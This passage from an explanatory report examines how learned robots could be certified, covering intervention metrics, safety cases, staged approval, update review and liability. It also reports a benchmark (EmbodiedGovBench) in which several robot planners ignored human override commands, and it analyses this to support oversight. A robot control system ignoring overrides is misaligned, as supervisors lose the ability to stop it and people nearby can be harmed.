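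Near misses should be recorded in the same system as accidents, because the reports would contain almost all the same information. For example, a drilling robot might stop a centimetre from a cable because a worker pressed the stop button. Whether the law should require makers to file near-miss reports is a separate question.

### Time between interventions

Human interventions are much more frequent than injuries, so a company can track them after every update. The mean time between human interventions is the robot's working hours divided by the number of times a person had to step in. Ando notes that this measure is rarely a central result in robot benchmarks.

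The excavator in the earlier example had 12 interventions in 400 hours, or one every 33 hours on average, but this estimate is imprecise. If interventions occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19 to 65 hours. Suppose the excavator then has six interventions in the 400 hours after an update. Even if the update had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 24% of the time, so the contractor should collect more hours before concluding that the new version is better.

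A company can also improve the figure without improving the robot. Adding 400 hours in which the excavator idles or drives along an empty track raises the mean from 33 hours to 67. Keeping the excavator away from wet clay has a similar effect. The company might classify remote corrections as "assistance" and leave them out, or count five stops in one trench as a single intervention. It might give each supervisor more machines, so that they miss moments when they should step in. The most dangerous method is to pressure supervisors to intervene less, which improves the figure by stopping people from preventing accidents.

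Fixed definitions would prevent some of these problems. The intervention count should include every stop, correction and takeover, and show separately those the robot requested. Operating hours should include only active work, split by task and conditions. Companies should publish damage and near misses alongside the intervention figure, because a drop in interventions is a bad sign if damage rises.

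Besides judging the recorded stops, independent reviewers can look for missed ones by watching a random sample of hours in which nobody stepped in. If they watch 40 such hours of the excavator's work and find two moments when somebody should have stopped it, the full 400 hours probably contain about 20 missed stops. If the 12 recorded interventions were all necessary too, the machine needed help about once every 12.5 hours instead of once every 33. Two moments are too few for a precise estimate, but they would justify watching more recordings before giving the supervisor a second machine.

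## Proposals for stricter certification

A contractor can now decide alone whether to have a supervisor oversee a second excavator. Several researchers and standards bodies want an outside authority to assess the excavator first. Their proposals rest on argument and expert judgement, because nobody has compared injury rates under strict and lenient certification of learned robots.

### Who proposes what

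*Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, makes the broadest proposal. It reviews US, EU and UK policy and concludes that the rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars leave large gaps. A preprint version, *Embodied AI* (2025), describes three safety gaps. No certification process fits robots that move between homes, shops and public places. Few reliable benchmarks exist, and no law requires companies to use them. The rules on monitoring after sale are vague; for example, it is unclear whether the right to correct a machine under EU machinery law means steering it or sending it an update.

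Perlo and colleagues want national authorities to require safety evaluations and certification before a robot enters public use. The maker would supply a *model card* listing the training data, benchmark results, intended operating domain and safety measures. Authorities could then confine the robot to that domain and audit the maker. Requirements would rise with risk, so a toy would need fewer tests than a self-driving limousine. They set no pass marks and leave open whether a national laboratory or private companies should do the testing.

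The review overstates how much outside testing Europe already requires. It states that notified bodies test machines in general, although most manufacturers assess their own machines. It also calls two EU record-keeping rules contradictory because one requires keeping records for a year and the other for at least six months, but a manufacturer that keeps records for a year satisfies both.

In *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*, Hawkins and McDermid (2026) recommend that companies cover ethics, system safety and the AI model in a single safety case. They wrote the briefing for an industrial-safety initiative that works with a policy group in Cambridge, and they present assurance as a foundation for adopting robots, not a barrier. Both also helped write the academic paper that sets out this framework, so the two publications count as one expert opinion.

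The *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026), by the standards organisation ASTM International and the government agency Enterprise Singapore, draws on a workshop with more than 140 industry representatives. It calls for certificates that cover a specific setting, such as a hospital ward, along with new validation after updates and a safety monitor outside the neural network. It states, without giving a source, that a policy with 95% accuracy in the laboratory often drops to 60% in the field. The LIBERO-Plus simulations make a drop of that size plausible but don't show that it is typical.

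ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, has published the outcome of a 2026 forum session that compares robots with aviation, nuclear power and rail. Each of those industries has independent safety certification, and the document finds no equivalent for AI in open physical settings. This finding is too broad for surgical robots, which medical regulators already assess, but it applies well to a learned drilling robot.

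### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets a goal, and the company has to show how it will meet that goal. This suits learned robots because regulators don't yet know which tests to prescribe.

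Part of a safety case for a ceiling-drilling robot might look like this:

- **Claim:** the robot does not drill into cables in bare concrete ceilings.
- **Argument:** a worker scans the ceiling and maps the cables. The safety layer blocks any hole within 50 millimetres of a mapped cable, and the arm drills within 5 millimetres of the planned point.
- **Evidence:** scanner trials on slabs with known cables, tests of the safety layer, and measurements of several thousand holes.

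An assessor then looks for *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument might fail. Suppose the scanner trials used slabs with one layer of steel bars, but the building's slabs have two. The trial results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim. If a robot hit a mapped cable on another site, that would contradict the claim directly. The maker can answer a defeater with new evidence, a change to the robot or a narrower claim, such as one limited to ceilings with a single layer of steel.

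Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Habli and colleagues agree with critics that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Industries adopt them mainly because the method seems sensible. A regulator could make a safety case less likely to be a formality by paying an outside team to search for defeaters (reasons the safety argument might be wrong) before it decides whether to certify a robot.

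### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, applies safety cases to autonomous vehicles. It lists the topics a safety case must cover, such as sensing, interaction with people, maintenance and software changes, and describes common pitfalls. It requires an independent assessment but sets no pass/fail criteria, so two manufacturers can comply with very different evidence.

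UL 4600 also requires *safety performance indicators*, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold in use. For the drilling robot, one indicator could be the distance between each hole and its planned point. If the robot starts drilling holes 8 millimetres away, part of the safety case has failed, and the maker has to find out why before the error uses up the 50-millimetre margin.

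UL Solutions, a company that sells testing and certification, recommends applying automotive safety methods to robots. Much would carry over, but unlike a car, which should avoid touching people, a surgical robot has to touch the patient. The safety standard UL 4600 also deals mainly with vehicles that drive without human supervision. A version for robots would need limits on contact force and tests of human override and handover of control.

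The University of York's method, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), structures the part of a safety case that concerns a learned model. Its 2021 guidance has six stages, applied here to the drilling policy:

1. Scope: state what the policy has to do for the robot to be safe, and in which operating domain.
2. Requirements: turn this into measurable limits, such as drilling within 5 millimetres of the mark with the camera up to five degrees out of line.
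3. Data: show that the recordings are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced across conditions, and keep training and test data apart.
4. Learning: justify the choice of model and how the developers trained it.
5. Verification: test the finished model on data its developers did not use.
6. Deployment: show that it still meets the limits inside the robot, and that the robot copes when the model is wrong.

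Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument, so an assessor can trace a result back to the hazard it addresses. York wrote the guidance mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use. A policy trained on demonstrations fits that description, but stored recordings can't fully test it, so stage 5 also has to include complete runs in simulation and on a robot.

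Habli and colleagues use AMLAS for models with a single purpose and a separate argument for general-purpose models. A VLA model needs both, because its developers build it by training a general-purpose model on robot data. A further argument covers the complete system, including backup sensors and human oversight. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025), which reports a workshop with regulatory and assurance bodies, similarly calls for evidence from a mixture of simulation, physical tests and real-world experiments.

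### Approval in stages

A certificate can cover a narrow operating domain at first and expand as evidence accumulates. Singapore does something similar with autonomous shuttles. According to ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore, a human safety operator stays on board until the shuttles meet the national standard for autonomous vehicles.

A hospital delivery robot might first work on the ground floor at night with an attendant walking behind it. Adding daytime work requires evidence from daytime operation, so the attendant could accompany the robot by day while the hospital records each intervention. If the attendant rarely had to intervene, the regulator could let a remote supervisor take over. The certificate should also specify which events, such as a collision with a patient, would narrow the robot's approved operating domain again.

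More severe harm can require a different kind of evidence as well as more of it. Suppose a regulator tolerates one blocked corridor in 100 delivery trips but only one dropped patient in 100,000 lifts. About 300 trials without a failure can support the first limit, but the second would take about 300,000. No maker will run that many, so a lifting robot would need a safety function, such as a sling that holds the patient if the arms let go. The regulator should also consider whether doctors could repair the injury and whether a person would have time to prevent it.

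Staged approval exposes the first users to more uncertainty than later ones. A surgical patient can consent to that, but according to the ITU document, robots often work near people who never agreed to their presence. On a building site, workers from other trades should therefore stay out of the room where the robot is working during the early stages.

### Updates and incident reports

ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore argue that a one-time certificate is insufficient for systems that keep learning and whose safety changes daily. Few robots in dangerous work are likely to fit that description, because critical uses do not allow AI systems to learn during operation, according to DeepSync's *AI in Robotics* (2026), a policy brief from EU-funded projects. The brief also says that no consolidated test methods exist. The more common problem is a learned control policy that stays fixed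 during use but that its maker retrains and replaces every few months.

Requiring makers to repeat every test after each update would discourage them from fixing faults. An examiner could instead start by running the old and new versions on the same 10,000 simulated scenes. Both might succeed in 95% of them, yet the new version might fail 200 scenes that the old one passed and pass 200 that the old one failed. The success rates wouldn't reveal those 200 new failures, so the examiner would look at each one and repeat physical trials for the dangerous kinds. As in the FDA's change control plans, the maker and regulator could agree on this procedure in advance.

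Makers need to tell the regulator about every update, including those they consider minor. Perlo and colleagues note that Chinese officials have announced rules on remote software updates for self-driving cars because an update can conceal a defect. A change that only lowers the robot's speed limit could be released immediately and tested afterward, provided the slower movement creates no new danger.

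Mandatory incident reporting already exists in related fields. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and it publishes the data. US employers have to report deaths at work within 8 hours and amputations within 24, but no rule requires reports to state which version of a policy a robot was running.

A certificate could require the maker to report serious injuries within days, and near misses, interventions and working hours every quarter. If every near miss triggered an investigation, sites might stop recording them. But some events should have automatic consequences. If a robot drills into a live cable, for instance, its software version should be suspended at every site until the maker finds the cause, because every robot running it may share the flaw.

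Perlo and colleagues also recommend recorders that keep the sensor data from the minutes before an accident. They acknowledge the privacy problem, which would be serious in a hospital because the recordings would show patients.

### What EmbodiedGovBench measures

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot's control software obeys rules while the robot works. The tests comprised 125 scenarios in simulated homes, 25 each on forbidden actions, degraded sensors, recovery from faults, upgrades and human override. In about a fifth of the scenarios, no response could satisfy every requirement.

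Researchers compared four planners. The task-only planner aimed only to complete the task. Another imitated SayCan, in which a language model proposes actions and a score filters out those that seem infeasible. A third imitated Code-as-Policies, which writes short programs to control the robot. The rule-checking planner was the task-only planner with an added layer that checks permissions and software versions, limits retries and keeps a log.

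| Planner | Upgrades detected | Permission violations after upgrade | Score for adapting the plan (0 to 1) | Overrides obeyed | All tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only | 40% | 50% | 0 | 0% | 89.6% |
| SayCan-style | 68% | 28% | 0 | 0% | 89.6% |
| Code-as-Policies | 40% | 47% | 0 | 40% | 88.0% |
| Rule-checking | 100% | 0% | 0.32 | 100% | 69.6% |

The rule-checking planner detected every upgrade but scored only 0.32 for checking and adapting its plan afterwards. In the override scenarios, it completed 52% of the tasks, while the two planners that ignored every override completed all of them. An ordinary test of task completion would therefore have ranked those two planners first.

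The recovery results are much less informative. All four planners scored close to 1, although they completed only 44 to 48% of the tasks in the recovery scenarios. Blind retries scored high because they rarely broke a rule. Qin and colleagues conclude that their scenarios did not test recovery hard enough.

None of the four planners was a trained robot policy, and an "upgrade" was a new version number, a changed permission or a withdrawn function, not a retrained network. The researchers designed both the rule-checking layer and the test that rewards it. Some of their figures also conflict. They report in one place that the Code-as-Policies planner detected 40% of degraded conditions, and in another that it detected 88%. The benchmark is a useful template for testing upgrades and overrides, but it provides no evidence about how commercial robots would perform.

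### Two illustrative certificates

The following certificates are illustrations and do not come from any standard. Both describe a first stage of approval.

| Requirement | Ceiling-drilling robot | Robot that clips and cuts tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Bare concrete ceilings, in rooms closed to other trades, after a scan for cables that day | Clipping and cutting in planned gallbladder removals, with named endoscopes, after a surgeon has exposed both tubes |
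| Stress tests | Dust, glare, a displaced camera and worn bits. 3,000 holes near buried cables, spread over many different slabs, with no cable contact | Smoke, blood, a rotated endoscope, scarring and unusual anatomy. 59 excised organs with no wrong cut proposed, then live animals |
| Override | A stop button on the operator's belt and another on the robot. Neither counts as protection against cables | A pedal that halts the instruments but maintains their grip, and a manual release. 59 surgeons each refuse a staged wrong cut |
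| Escalation | The robot withdraws the bit and calls if the resistance is unexpected. It can wait until someone answers | The robot asks before every cut. If the surgeon doesn't answer a call, the assistant takes over within a set time |
| Monitoring | The position of every hole, and an electrical test of nearby circuits after each shift | Video and force records, and a check on every patient after 30 days |
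| After retraining | Simulation, then all 3,000 holes again | Simulation, then 59 new organs. New surgeon trials if the speed, display or handover changes |

The drilling robot undergoes far more trials than the surgical robot because drilling trials are quick and cheap. Each surgical trial uses up an organ, so certification of the surgical robot relies more on the surgeon.

After 59 organs with no wrong proposals, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that the policy proposes a wrong cut in fewer than 5% of operations. The 59 refusals similarly suggest that surgeons would miss fewer than 5% of wrong proposals. If the two errors were independent, the robot would make a wrong cut in fewer than 0.25% of operations (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). This is close to the rate assumed earlier for bile duct injuries by surgeons, 3 in 1,000.

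The policy's errors and the surgeon's are probably not independent, because anatomy that confuses the policy may also confuse the surgeon. The staged cuts should therefore use confusing anatomy, and the first patients should have straightforward anatomy.

The drilling operator can't provide the same protection against hidden cables, so the certificate requires a scan instead of approval for each hole. It also sets no time limit for answering a call, because the drilling robot can wait safely.

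The monitoring differs because some harm appears late. A damaged bile duct may cause symptoms only after the patient has gone home. A drill can nick a cable's insulation without cutting the power, so the drilling certificate includes an electrical test.

### Safer machines that arrive late

Industry mainly objects that certification costs money and delays useful machines. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association that welcomed the EU's Digital Omnibus, focuses on compliance costs for smaller companies. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes a similar argument about AI in general and directs federal agencies to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder it. Zhao Yuli, an executive at the Chinese robot maker Galbot, described Beijing as prioritising large-scale deployment, according to MLex (2026).

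Delaying a robot's use to certify it can also lead to injuries. Suppose manual overhead drilling injures 50 workers a year, an uncertified robot would reduce this to 30, and a certified one to 20. If certification takes a year, 20 more workers are injured in that year than if the uncertified robot had been used. The certified robot then prevents ten more injuries a year than the uncertified one would, so it takes two years of use to offset the delay. If certification prevented only one more injury a year, this would take 20 years, and a better robot would probably have replaced this one by then.

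The argument for approving robots quickly is strong when the manual job is dangerous and the tests barely improve the robot. It is much weaker for a surgical robot, because surgeons already do the operation with few serious injuries. Staged approval shortens the delay from testing, since a drilling robot can start work in closed rooms while its maker gathers evidence for approval in busier ones.

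### Tests, standards and assessors

Makers can design products that perform better in a regulator's tests than in ordinary use. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A robot maker could get a similar result without cheating, as the LIBERO-Plus retraining showed. Besides withholding some test conditions, examiners can retest robots taken from customers' sites to find out whether the maker submitted an unusually good one for certification.

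Others worry that early standards will fix requirements before the technology settles. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore report, in discussing data governance, that industry wants clear common expectations, not rigid rules. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, considers rules that arrive too late the greater danger. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) plans layered assessments for each type of robot, starting with practical applications and simulation, and intends them as a basis for a future standard. Its robotics group includes manufacturers such as Kawasaki Heavy Industries and Hitachi.

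A regulator can avoid much of this problem by specifying results instead of designs. A limit on how far an instrument travels after someone presses stop will still make sense if VLA models disappear, but a rule requiring a particular kind of neural network or a fixed number of cameras may not. The limits will still need regular review because the early ones will be based on few trials.

The shortage of qualified assessors is harder to solve. Perlo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect existing consumer-safety laboratories, which test materials and locking mechanisms, to evaluate learned robots. The EU has already faced a similar shortage with medical devices. In 2023 it extended its deadlines for certifying older devices under the new regulation, partly because notified bodies lacked capacity.

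Updates would make the shortage of assessors worse. If each robot model had four updates a year and each update took an assessor one month to review, 150 models would keep fifty assessors fully occupied, leaving no time for new robots. Automated simulation would help, and governments could start by requiring outside certification for the uses that can cause the worst injuries.

New assessors may also lack independence. Controls, Drives & Automation, a trade publication, reports that the US accreditation body ANAB has accredited Nvidia's inspection laboratory to evaluate robotic AI systems. ANAB examined the laboratory's competence and impartiality, but Nvidia sells computers and software to robot makers and benefits when their robots reach the market. Regulators could let such laboratories prepare evidence and have someone else make the final decision.

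### Whether liability is enough

A maker that has to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, and it knows its robot better than any regulator does. Insurers can charge more for dangerous machines. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that market pressure may favour safe makers, but they expect competition to push companies away from safety.

The law is also changing to make claims easier. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers software and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how a self-driving car drives. Perlo and colleagues consider this a useful precedent for robots.

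Compensation is a poor substitute for prevention when a robot cuts a bile duct or electrocutes a worker, and a small company may go bankrupt before it pays. The injured person also needs evidence of what the robot did, which may not exist unless certification required the robot to have a recorder. Liability may well be enough for minor, repairable damage. If a delivery robot scratches a door, the hospital can claim the cost of repair, and requiring thousands of trials to prevent scratches would be wasteful.

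Certification can also weaken liability. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore say it is unclear whether a certificate would relieve the seller of responsibility. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the FDA's premarket approval blocks most state-law claims over a device's safety. If a surgical robot approved this way injured a patient through an error too rare to appear in its trials, the patient might have no claim against the maker. Lawmakers who introduce stricter certification should therefore state that it does not protect the maker from such claims.
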